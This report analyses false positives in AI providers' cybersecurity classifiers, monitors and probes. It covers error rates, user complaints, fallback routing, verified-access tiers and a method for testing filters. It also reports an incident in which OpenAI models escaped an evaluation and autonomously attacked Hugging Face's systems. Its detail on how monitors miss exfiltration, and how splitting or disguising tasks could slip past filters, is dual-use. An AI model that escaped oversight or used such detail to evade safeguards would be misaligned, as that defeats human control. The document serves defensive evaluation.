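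These percentages reveal something about the test. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the 3.8% of wrong labels must equal 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which means that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. Only about a quarter of the test could have exposed a false positive. In a set of 400 prompts, for example, about 108 would have been harmless, and a clean result on 108 still allows a true false-positive rate of up to 3.4%. (The two error rates are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because the story had first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful.)

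Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for live use. It thinks the classifier performed well, partly because the classifier caught test attacks by staff who didn't know it was running.

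The sample was small, but a larger one of the same kind might not have helped. The test prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while people following the news wrote prompts that fell somewhere in between. The same problem arises in security whenever a serious vulnerability becomes public and thousands of administrators start asking about an exploit that hardly anyone had mentioned the week before.

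### Checking twice

The second review in the nuclear system corrected the first. Claude Code's action classifier applies the same idea to each action, in two stages that receive the same text and differ only in the final instruction.

The second stage examines only what the first has flagged, so it can reverse a block but can't block anything the first stage allowed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-positive rate and raise the miss rate. In Anthropic's test, false positives fell from 8.5% to 0.4% and misses rose from 6.6% to 17%.

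The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger in a command, such as overwriting a project's history, but wrongly classified the command as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

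At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a user whose session sends 200 harmless actions to the classifier has about a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. With the first stage alone, the user could expect 17 false blocks. The tool calls tested came from Anthropic employees, and a penetration tester's commands would probably be blocked more often. The 0.4% rate also applies only to the action classifier, so it can't be used to estimate how often a misuse classifier blocks a document.

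Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper its researchers published in January 2026, describes a system in which a first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The system includes a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic. An earlier version, from 2025, had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

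Anthropic developed these classifiers mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which few conversations come near, so the 0.05% figure can't be used to estimate rates for cybersecurity. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a related design in Opus 5, where a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and forwards the requests it flags. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests, but its wider permissions may explain the difference just as well as its design.

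### Why long inputs cause errors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing kinds of probe performed badly when they moved from short inputs to long ones. Results from a quiz, or from the one-sentence NotInject prompts, may therefore not apply to a long incident report.

A probe that scores a text piece by piece has to combine the scores into one decision, and the obvious methods fail as the text grows. For example, a probe might average the scores and flag any text above 0.3. If a text has two passages that score 0.9 and 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the probe flags it. If the passage scoring 0.9 is among 99 others that score 0.05, the average falls below 0.06 and the probe misses it.

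Taking the highest score avoids that problem but creates false positives. If each harmless passage has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a document with 100 passages has a 9.5% chance of being flagged, and one with 1,000 passages has a 63% chance. Passages in the same document share a subject and a style, so in practice the errors would cluster in certain documents, and the share of documents flagged would rise more slowly with length. Malware reports are likely to be among those documents, because nearly every page contains material that raises the score.

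The DeepMind researchers designed new ways of combining the scores, and one of them, MultiMax, handled the difference in length. For other changes, such as conversations with several turns or attempts to trick the filter, the probes also needed varied training data. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the computation required. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, so current filters may handle long documents better than the simple examples above suggest.

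There is little evidence from deployed filters on whether longer contexts cause more blocks. In the one direct comparison by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra's filter stopped slightly fewer tasks when earlier work stayed in the context, the opposite of what one would expect if length alone caused blocks. But OpenAI's warning about interruptions to Astra, as Kelly quotes it, mentions "tasks in which an agent is running for an extended period" and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of those interruptions may be unrelated to what the agent has read, because OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised behaviour by the model, and a longer run gives that monitor more actions to check.

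## Reports from users and incident responders

The published false-positive rates don't cover the longest and messiest security work, such as investigating a break-in while it is still going on. Evidence about such work comes from people who were blocked and described what happened. A careful report can establish that a filter stopped harmless work, and sometimes how the text reached the model, but not how often this happens. Reports also seldom isolate the cause, because most people who are blocked look for another way to finish their work instead of resending the same request with one thing changed.

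### Hugging Face's attack logs

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got into part of the company's production systems in July 2026. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from this log, extract signs of the intrusion, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

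Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of the system the attacker used to control its agents. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

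Hugging Face attributes the blocks to the attack material. That is probably right, but the company reports no test that would prove it. GLM-5.2's success is weak evidence, because a self-hosted model has no provider's filter and could have done the task whatever triggered the blocks. The instructions could also have contributed, since a request to map stolen credentials resembles something an intruder would ask for. Sending the same instructions with a harmless log would have shown whether the instructions alone triggered the filter.

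Even if the log triggered the filter, the case is weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary. The log contained working attack commands that someone else could reuse, so a filter that interpreted every line correctly might still have blocked it. It's also unclear how many requests failed. A log this long probably took many requests, so even a filter that blocks very few could have interrupted the work.

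Hugging Face doesn't name the providers or specify whether a filter or the model itself refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Platformer says only that they were from OpenAI or Anthropic. A filter is the likelier cause, because Saebo and colleagues later found that filters accounted for nearly all refusals by closed models. If Fable was one of the models, a stricter cyber classifier may have made a block more likely. Fable 5 had returned to service with that classifier on 1 July, about two weeks before the investigation. Anthropic's policy lists incident response as benign, so a block by its filter would have been either a mistake or part of the safety margin.

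Hugging Face complained that usage policies bound its investigators but not its attacker, whom it had not yet identified. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attacking agents were its own models, which had escaped from an evaluation. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the models were running without the cyber safeguards the company applies to its products.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that responders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged" during an incident. His mention of flagged accounts suggests that a restriction on the whole account is another possible cause. Delangue's business depends on open models and he has opposed limits on them, so he has an interest in the story. But the company's own disclosure is fairly restrained. In it, the company says the experience is not an argument against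 safeguards on hosted models, and recommends that defenders have a self-hosted model ready before an incident.

### Trivial edits blocked in April

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with safeguards that automatically block requests for prohibited or high-risk cyber work, and users soon complained. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* links the complaints to an updated classifier for Anthropic's acceptable use policy.

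Some of the blocked requests had no apparent connection with security. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user's bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, gives examples such as changing a flag from true to false, reversing a test and writing "Hello, world!". The error message attributed the block to Anthropic's usage policy.

Such a block cannot come from a trigger word in the typed request, but it could come from one elsewhere in the context. The user's steps for reproducing the error begin with opening a file in a project, and the report does not include that file or the rest of the context. The user also noticed that the error became more frequent even when the prompt stayed the same. Suspicious material accumulating in the conversation could explain the increase, but so could a change in the filter or chance. Running the same prompt in an empty project would have been a useful comparison.

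In a second thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff says the error came from Anthropic and Cursor only passed it on. It describes Opus 4.7's filters as noticeably stricter than Opus 4.6's, with many false positives on legitimate code. This is better evidence than one user's complaint because Cursor receives errors from many customers. However, the reply gives no count, and Cursor had an obvious reason to say the fault lay elsewhere.

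Some of that month's refusals in Claude Code have a different explanation. rentierdigital read the issue reports and describes a recurring pattern in *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*. A subagent (a helper started by the main agent) reads a few files, then stops and returns a polite report, instead of an error, that a system instruction forbids it to augment the code. rentierdigital traces this to three sentences that Anthropic adds to every file Claude reads.

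If that is correct, these were model refusals, and the text that triggered them was in the tool result but not in the user's file. A user who tried both pasting a file and having Claude read it would see only the second fail, and might conclude that a filter is stricter with tool results. The reports of polite refusals support the blogger's explanation, since a filter's block would normally appear as an error or a notice. But rentierdigital claims that every Claude Code refusal report from April reads this way, and the explanation doesn't fit the usage-policy errors that Cursor's customers were getting at the same time.

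### Ordinary programming flagged in Codex

Users of OpenAI's Codex have filed similar reports on GitHub, where OpenAI develops the software. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one from April in which OpenAI's classifier flagged a user who was reorganising the interface code of their own program and had written no prompts about security. In another, the user was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. A third user was working on a video downloader that read their own browser cookies, which can contain login credentials, so this work, unlike the other two cases, resembled something suspicious.

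As with Cursor, the trigger could have been in files that Codex had read. It could also have been in earlier work, since OpenAI was still applying checks to whole accounts. If OpenAI switched a user to a weaker model because of earlier work, the user would naturally blame the current task.

A later article, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), lists words that supposedly set off the classifier, including "token", "payload" and "exfiltration". Vaughan also asserts that a request to fix a signature check and a request to bypass someone else's would get similar scores. OpenAI doesn't publish these scores, and Vaughan reports no experiment, so the list is a guess based on what the complaints had in common.

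A word can appear in many complaints about blocked sessions without having caused any of the blocks. If 80% of a security team's sessions contain "payload" and the word has no effect on the filter, about 80% of the team's blocked sessions will contain it too. To find an effect, someone would have to compare blocked sessions with similar ones that passed, but users rarely post the ones that passed.

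Vaughan also believes that security terms accumulate during a session until even harmless commands get a high risk score. OpenAI does describe cumulative monitoring on its API, but it tracks suspicious activity, which may have little to do with particular words. Saebo and colleagues saw no sign of such a build-up in their single-session test.

The July reports are more closely related to defensive work. One user complained that Codex repeatedly hid responses during authorised defensive work on a local repository. Another said the classifiers on GPT-5.6 had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for a blue team. An earlier report described a false positive that also blocked the user from verifying their identity for Trusted Access, OpenAI's programme at the time for reducing such blocks. These accounts are plausible and describe a serious problem for the people involved, but their titles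 and summaries don't show which text the classifier received.

### The wrong model in February

In February 2026, OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex rerouted suspicious traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. On the afternoon of 12 February, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and posted the result in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread. The log contains a completed response from GPT-5.2 and no error.

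In another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, the commenter connorshinn said that a bug at OpenAI had flagged some users for cyber abuse by mistake and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. By that account, the affected users' vocabulary was irrelevant. The log is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because it shows which model answered but not the reason for the switch.

The subscriber later wrote that the switching had returned, even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI. Either the repair was incomplete or the later switching had another cause, such as an ordinary flag.

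The lack of notice led to speculation. One user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, accused the company of using false cybersecurity triggers to take the model away from people, and suspected that OpenAI was also testing different models on its customers. The same post quotes OpenAI's statement that it planned to notify users in all versions of Codex when such checks had rerouted them. According to Vaughan, Codex displayed a notice by late April.

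### The July release that blocked ordinary actions

Codex has an action classifier called Guardian, or auto-review. Version 0.144.0, released on 9 July, changed Guardian's instructions. Vaughan reports that Guardian then treated ordinary "git push" commands, which upload code to a shared repository, as attempts to steal data. It also reportedly blocked software package publishing and routine replacement of passwords and keys.

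OpenAI restored the old version on 13 July. In the release note quoted by Vaughan, OpenAI wrote that it had restored the previous policy, request format and tool behaviour "after rolling back a prompting regression". *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* (highlearningrate, 2026) also describes the rollback. Neither that account nor the quoted note mentions uploads, so Vaughan is the only source for that detail.

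If Vaughan is right, the false positives came from what the commands do, and a developer working on a recipe website would have met the same block as a malware analyst. The same command can upload code to a company's private repository or to a thief's server, depending on the address. The reviewer has to determine who controls that address, and when it can't, stricter instructions can make it treat the upload as theft.

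Such errors can stop more than one command. According to OpenAI's auto-review documentation, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. After a denial, Codex also tells the agent not to seek the same outcome by another route. This is sensible for real data theft, but it leaves an agent with a harmless upload little choice except to ask the user.

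According to the documentation, Codex's reviewer receives parts of the conversation and "tool evidence", whereas Claude Code sends its action classifier no tool results. A malware report that Codex has opened from disk could therefore be part of the reviewer's input when it judges a later, unrelated action. The July error doesn't establish whether this causes false positives.

Highlearningrate, citing a post by an OpenAI engineer, notes that in the same week Guardian changed, OpenAI also reversed an increase in context size and some experiments with how long models reason. Someone who found Codex worse on 10 July could have been noticing any of these changes.

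### Which failures become complaints

The number of complaints depends on more than the filter's error rate:

complaints = harmless sessions × share wrongly blocked × share of those that someone reports

Forty complaints from a million harmless sessions could mean that the filter blocked 0.4% of them and 1 in 100 affected users complained, or that it blocked 4% and 1 in 1,000 complained. A rise in complaints could come from a stricter filter, more users, or a news story that prompted people to report old annoyances.

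Vaughan's two articles cite 11 separate reports about Codex, numbered from 12125 in February to 32468 in July. GitHub numbers bug reports and proposed code changes in one series, so these are 11 of some 20,000 entries. They don't show whether false positives are rare or common, because they were selected for being about false positives and most people who lose an answer to a filter never open a report.

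The number of complaints about a filter depends heavily on whether users can see its blocks. In February, the Codex subscriber found the wrong model only by searching a log, and users who didn't check presumably blamed a temporary slowdown. Fable 5 launched in June with a different kind of hidden safeguard, which made the model less helpful with requests about developing advanced language models without notifying the user. A false positive from a hidden safeguard looks like a poor answer, so it produces few complaints about filters. When a provider makes the same safeguard visible, complaints can rise even if its accuracy stays the same.

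Publicity favours some reports over others. The Hugging Face incident appeared in many outlets and helped to bring about the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Platformer describes as a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations launched by Nvidia, but all this coverage concerns one investigation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, repeated a developer's claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that the claim came from one person who had used the model. It reached a wide audience because it supported an argument about regulation. Nobody would have had a similar reason to repeat a report that an American model had fixed 15 bugs without trouble.

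These biases mostly affect counts and comparisons. They don't make an individual report false, and a log or an exact error message can still be good evidence of what happened to one user.

### How the providers answered

In its replies, OpenAI has mostly treated false positives as faults to correct. Its staff told the user flagged while reorganising interface code, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier". They did not identify the trigger, so other users could not learn from the reply which text to suspect. OpenAI had said it expected its rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could be true across all Codex users even if the share is much higher among those whose work resembles an attack.

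Anthropic has been more open about the trade-off. After protests against Fable 5's hidden safeguard, it apologised for making the wrong choice and explained its reasoning in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weak points, so it has to be robust. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard, which can be narrower, to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Flagged requests would from then on fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026).

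At the same time, Anthropic warned Fortune (2026) that users "may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers, and said it was working to reduce them as fast as possible. Anthropic presented the extra errors as temporary, and was talking about AI development, not cybersecurity. Three weeks later, when it returned Fable 5 to service, it explained the enlarged safety margin and gave its clearest admission that it blocks harmless cyber requests on purpose. A security analyst who complained about a block that July might therefore have been reporting a filter that worked as Anthropic intended.

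OpenAI has since released a version of Codex (0.166.0, on 29 October) that explains safety blocks more clearly and offers a choice of safer follow-up prompts, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

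## How a block affects a long session, and how to design for it

A clearer notice is enough for someone who asked a single question. It helps less when an agent has been working for two hours, because the text that caused the block stays in the context and the agent sends it again with the next request.

### Why one document can stop everything after it

An agent sends its whole history with every request, as the sample programs in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* show. If a malware report enters the history in round 5 of a 40-round session, the agent sends it to Anthropic 36 times.

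The misuse classifiers rescreen the text that caused a block each time the user sends a message. Anthropic explains in its guide to Claude Code's errors that the check covers the full conversation, so a new message in the same session usually triggers the same refusal. Closing the session and resuming it later doesn't help, since the transcript on disk still contains the text.

According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions in Claude Code in April 2026 and got the same error every time. The site also reported that even a simple follow-up message could fail, which forced researchers to start over. Anthropic's safeguards target exploit development, so Anthropic may have intended the original blocks, but the simple follow-ups failed because of earlier content in the session.

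A document that passes once can still trigger a block later in the session. Suppose its score is just below the threshold and varies slightly with the surrounding text, so that each screening has an independent 1% chance of ending in a block. Over 36 screenings, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. The real figure is probably lower, because most of the text stays the same and the classifier's decisions should be similar each time. Still, a block may be caused by an earlier file rather than the one the agent opened last.

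Anthropic tells developers that they must reset the context after a refusal before continuing. They can remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the entire history. Claude Code users can return to a checkpoint before that turn with "/rewind", or start a new conversation with "/clear" if they can't tell which turn was responsible. When an agent has been reading files, the turn may be a tool result that the user never saw. Rewinding then removes the text only until the agent opens the file again, so the user also has to change the instructions.

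### How small error rates add up

If each of n harmless actions has the same independent chance f of a false block, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's action classifier, the chance of at least one block is 4% in 10 actions, 18% in 50, 55% in 200 and 87% in 500, assuming blocks are independent.

The formula assumes that false blocks are independent, which is almost certainly wrong because errors share causes. For example, if the classifier doesn't recognise a company's own server, it may block every upload to it. The average rate can then stay at 0.4% while the blocks are concentrated in fewer sessions. In an extreme case, one session in ten might have a 4% error rate while the other nine have no false blocks. A 200-action session would still average 0.8 false blocks, but only about 10% of sessions would have any, and those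 would average eight.

Runs of false blocks are another sign that the errors are not independent. If they were, three in a row would occur in only about 1 in 80,000 sessions of 200 actions. Yet Anthropic has a rule for three blocks in a row and says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure.

Anthropic reported in August that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, which uses auto mode, had included a denial. Under the simple formula, that would correspond to about 26 actions per session. This is a rough check, and it doesn't show how errors cluster, because Anthropic doesn't report how long Gusto's sessions are and some of the denials were presumably correct.

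The dependence is even stronger for misuse classifiers. After a first block, the next request contains the same text and will probably fail too, so the formula can at best estimate the chance of that first block.

The damage also depends on what happens after a block. If every false block ended the session, 55% of harmless 200-action sessions would never finish. In auto mode, Claude receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. A false positive then leads to a single retry, and Anthropic says Claude usually finds an alternative. The explanation is brief, and in most sessions it is only the name of the rule Claude broke, such as "Data Exfiltration".

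After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the original design, a run with no user present ended at that point, but under the current rules Claude keeps working without running the blocked action. Neither limit counts denials caused by a separate safety check refusing the action classifier's own request, so a session could keep running into such denials without triggering the pause.

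A misuse classifier can't easily work this way, because the software could only tell Claude about the block by sending another request containing the same text.

### Fallback, step by step

Fallback deals with a misuse classifier's block by changing the model and leaving the text alone. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.1 opens an incident report and the cyber classifier stops the request. The API returns a successful response marked as a refusal, with the category "cyber". (The category is empty if the refusal doesn't fit a named policy area.)

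The same request then goes to another model. Claude's apps do this automatically, and for cybersecurity the substitute is Opus 4.8. On the API, developers have to arrange it, either by adding a setting that makes Anthropic's servers retry within the same call or by having their own software send the request again. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the setting can't be turned on once for a whole account or session. Every request needs it, including those from retry buttons and from code that returns tool results.

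Only a classifier's refusal starts the retry, so a developer has to handle an overloaded server separately. If the substitute model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal, with the name of a model to try directly.

Once Opus 4.8 has answered, the API records that Opus served this conversation. For about an hour, later requests that include the setting go straight to Opus 4.8, which saves paying for attempts that Fable's classifiers would predictably stop. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so a request may still go to Fable during that time. After the hour, requests presumably go to Fable again, and because the report is still in the history, the block and the fallback to Opus are likely to repeat. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

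Subagents need their own fallback setting, because the parent's doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes. Without it, a blocked subagent receives a refusal. If a subagent falls back, it moves to Opus 4.8 and the other agents stay on Fable.

### What fallback costs

The main drawback of fallback is that the session continues on a less capable model, possibly long after the work has moved on from security. Opus 4.8 also can't read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 produced earlier in the conversation, so the API leaves it out. Opus 4.8 has its own filters, which stopped most of the lower-risk proofs of concept in tests by Saebo and colleagues. For that kind of work, fallback may only replace one refusal with another.

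Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching if they would rather wait than get a weaker answer. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to the other model.

A block partway through an answer also wastes work. Without fallback, developers should discard the partial output. With fallback, Opus 4.8 continues a streamed response from the text Fable had written, but it doesn't receive any tool calls Fable had started. If Fable was writing a file, the file's text was inside a tool call, so Opus 4.8 probably has to write it again. If the response isn't streamed, Opus 4.8 starts the answer over. In all these cases, Anthropic charges for what Fable had already produced.

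Monitoring that counts only errors misses these refusals. In a batch job, the API lists a refused request as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refusal ends the turn and the session goes idle, sometimes with the same stop reason as a completed turn. An overnight run could therefore stop at the first flagged report and look finished in the morning. But OpenAI's API returns an error when it cuts off access over suspicious cyber activity, so ordinary monitoring would catch that.

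Anthropic advises developers to record every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. But turns that go straight to the fallback model add to the second count without adding to the first, so they could hide refusals that nobody retried. Counting those turns separately would prevent this.

### Designing the session

Anthropic documents most of the facts behind the practices below, but it recommends only some of the practices themselves.

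The most useful design choice is probably to read security documents in a separate session or subagent. If a report enters the main session in round 10 of 60, a block can disrupt the remaining 50 rounds. If a subagent reads the report over five rounds and returns a summary, a block disrupts only those five. Anthropic documents that only the refused agent falls back, but the benefit of a separate reader is an inference from that behavior.

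Separation probably won't make blocks less common, since it made almost no difference in the one comparison by Saebo and colleagues. A subagent also starts without the user's earlier messages, so its instructions should include the real purpose of the task. However, stating a purpose has raised refusals in some systems and lowered them in others. The subagent's summary then enters the main session, where the filter screens it like any other text.

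Reading only the passages the task needs should help too, because each extra passage is another chance of a false positive, though this is also an inference. The choice of passages should depend on the task, not on guesses about what the filter will flag. Including the title and introduction also makes sense, because they show that the text is an incident report and not an intruder's notes.

When the model doesn't need to read a file, an ordinary program can copy, rename or convert it, so a misuse classifier should have nothing to check. The program should print a summary such as "42 files converted" instead of the files' contents, since anything it prints becomes a tool result. Anthropic documents that tool results enter the context but doesn't discuss this approach as a remedy for blocks.

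Users should save their work before an agent opens a document that might trigger a block, because Anthropic's instructions on resets involve clearing or rewinding the conversation, which removes the later turns. A saved transcript is a poor backup because it contains the flagged text. Finished files and a short progress note are better, and a new session can start from them. But if the note quotes the document at length, the new session may run into the same block.

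Finally, developers should log refusals by category and report the mistaken ones, as Anthropic recommends. The wording of Anthropic's refusal explanations can change, so a program should use the category instead of searching the explanation for words. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Claude Code shows a general usage-policy message even for a cybersecurity flag, so users can't identify the category from the message. Claude Code users can report mistaken refusals with "/feedback". OpenAI asks approved users who are still blocked to send the exact message, model, product, time and request ID, with a short redacted description of the task.

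It also helps to log which files and tool results were added since the last successful request. They are the most likely triggers, though earlier text may have contributed.

With all of these practices, the filter can still examine everything the model reads in its original form, so nothing is disguised. When a program moves a file instead of the model, neither the filter nor the model receives the text, so the model can't use it to help anyone. Disguising content means giving the model material in a form that the filter won't recognise. This defeats the filter's purpose whatever the user intends, because an attacker could do the same. Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces is also disguise, even though it resembles using subagents. Anthropic's advice to rephrase a blocked turn is legitimate when the new wording describes the same task more clearly, but not when it conceals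 the task.

### Verified access

People whose regular work triggers the filters can ask the provider to loosen them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" doesn't show whether the writer wants to fix the code or attack it, so OpenAI began to consider who was asking. The table compares its current programme, Daybreak, with Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

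| Tier | Who can apply | Main work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
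| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, secure code review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations must also confirm security measures, such as multi-factor login and replacing API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login must resist phishing and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Red Team Access also requires evidence of the team's work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, but is currently taking longer because of high demand.

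Approval loosens the cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onwards. It doesn't cover Fable, but verified users can get the same capabilities from Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Anthropic's article on model switching in Opus 5.5 says that model isn't in the programme, but the programme's own page, updated on 6 October, includes it and is more likely to be current.

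On Anthropic's Enterprise and API accounts, an administrator must assign the approved access to a role or workspace. Anthropic advises keeping each level of access in its own workspace or role, which fits with running security work in separate sessions. If an API organisation exceeds the user limit for one of the higher tiers, every workspace loses its access until the number of users falls. A long-running agent could therefore start being blocked even though neither its task nor the filter has changed.

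In every tier of approval, Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Its safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, also stay in place. By default, approval covers only independent bug-bounty research and work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients, and products that let customers prompt the model directly aren't eligible yet. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse.

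OpenAI's approval has no effect until an administrator enables the access and the user turns it on for a request. The switch is off by default in the Codex app. Developers who use GPT-6.1 Terra through the API should check that each agent's calls turn the access on, as they would with Anthropic's fallback setting.

The relief also depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but reducing them on GPT-6.2 Astra requires Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. A freelance malware analyst can therefore get verified and still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. Even Daybreak Red doesn't remove every safeguard, and neither tier covers products for outside customers.

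These programmes are a poor fit for someone like Hanto. Anthropic intends Defense Access mainly for people who regularly do security work, such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. A student summarising a chapter on malware may not qualify, and under Anthropic's policy shouldn't need to, because the work is benign. If a cyber classifier blocks the chapter anyway, the student can start a new session, accept an answer from another model or report the mistake.

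## How to test a filter on security documents

A team that can send a few thousand requests can find out whether a document's words, its subject or the route it arrived by causes a block. The team takes harmless security documents, changes one thing at a time and counts the blocks. A single blocked chapter doesn't show which of the three was the cause.

### Three texts for each document

The team should sample the documents it handles, such as incident reports, malware analyses and course notes. Documents with working exploit code need a separate group, since a filter might block them for the code alone.

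An editor then rewrites each document twice, once keeping the security vocabulary and once replacing it with neutral words, so that "the payload opened a shell" might become "the delivered program opened a command line". Both rewrites keep every fact, number and step. Comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing the neutral one with the original, because rewriting also changes the style. The editor uses neutral wording only for measurement, and only on documents that experts have already judged harmless, because it would disguise harmful material.

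The third text has the same length and layout but a different subject, such as a power cut that stopped a company's servers. If the filter blocks neutrally worded security reports more often than reports on other subjects, vocabulary alone can't explain the difference.

A language model can produce the rewrites in bulk. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes generating five variants of each harmless prompt, partly by softening or hardening its keywords. To check for harmlessness, it requires a combined safety score between 0.30 and 0.70 from three moderation models. That range favours borderline prompts, which helps in finding inconsistent refusals but would exaggerate the false-positive rate on ordinary documents. Letting classifiers decide which texts are harmless is also circular in a test of classifiers, so people should check the rewrites.

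| Comparison | What differs | What a gap in block rates suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Security wording and neutral wording, same route | Vocabulary | The words matter |
| Neutral security report and power-cut report, same route | Subject | The meaning matters |
| The same text by two routes | Route | The route matters |
| The wording gap on one route and on another | Both | The route changes the effect of the words |
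| The same request sent twice | Nothing | The filter's decisions vary by chance |

### Four routes

The tester tests each text in four ways: pasted into the user's message, uploaded as a file, returned by a tool, and written to a file by the model in a tool call. Plain-text files are best for uploads, because software may turn a PDF into page images or garble its text.

These routes differ in the position of the text, but also in the number of rounds and the rest of the context. An agent needs an extra round to read a file with a tool, and each round gives the filter another chance to block. The agent's context also contains tool descriptions that a plain chat lacks. To control for these differences, the tester can include the same tool descriptions in every session and have the agent open an unrelated file before it handles a pasted or uploaded document.

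File writing is the hardest route to isolate, because the model must receive a document before it can copy it, so a block could come from the input or the output. The tester should paste the report in two sessions, asking for a paragraph count in one and a copy in a file in the other. Extra blocks in the copying session must come from the output or from the request to copy. Copying the power-cut report too shows how many blocks the request causes by itself. Published text could also set off Anthropic's filter against copying, so the team should use documents it wrote itself.

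### What to hold fixed

The test of 19 action classifiers in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) is a good model for the design. They reworded or translated only the user's request and kept every tool call, tool result and label byte-identical. They also included a version that differed only in its spacing. Any change of verdict on that version is noise, which affected between 0% and 12.7% of verdicts, depending on the classifier.

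With each classifier's own noise subtracted, rewording the request in English changed at most 1.4% of any general-purpose model's verdicts. For two models trained specifically to judge agents, it changed 1.8% and 3.5% of verdicts. This is mild evidence against a large effect of wording. But the requests were about topics such as travel and banking, and the vocabulary of the documents the agents read stayed the same.

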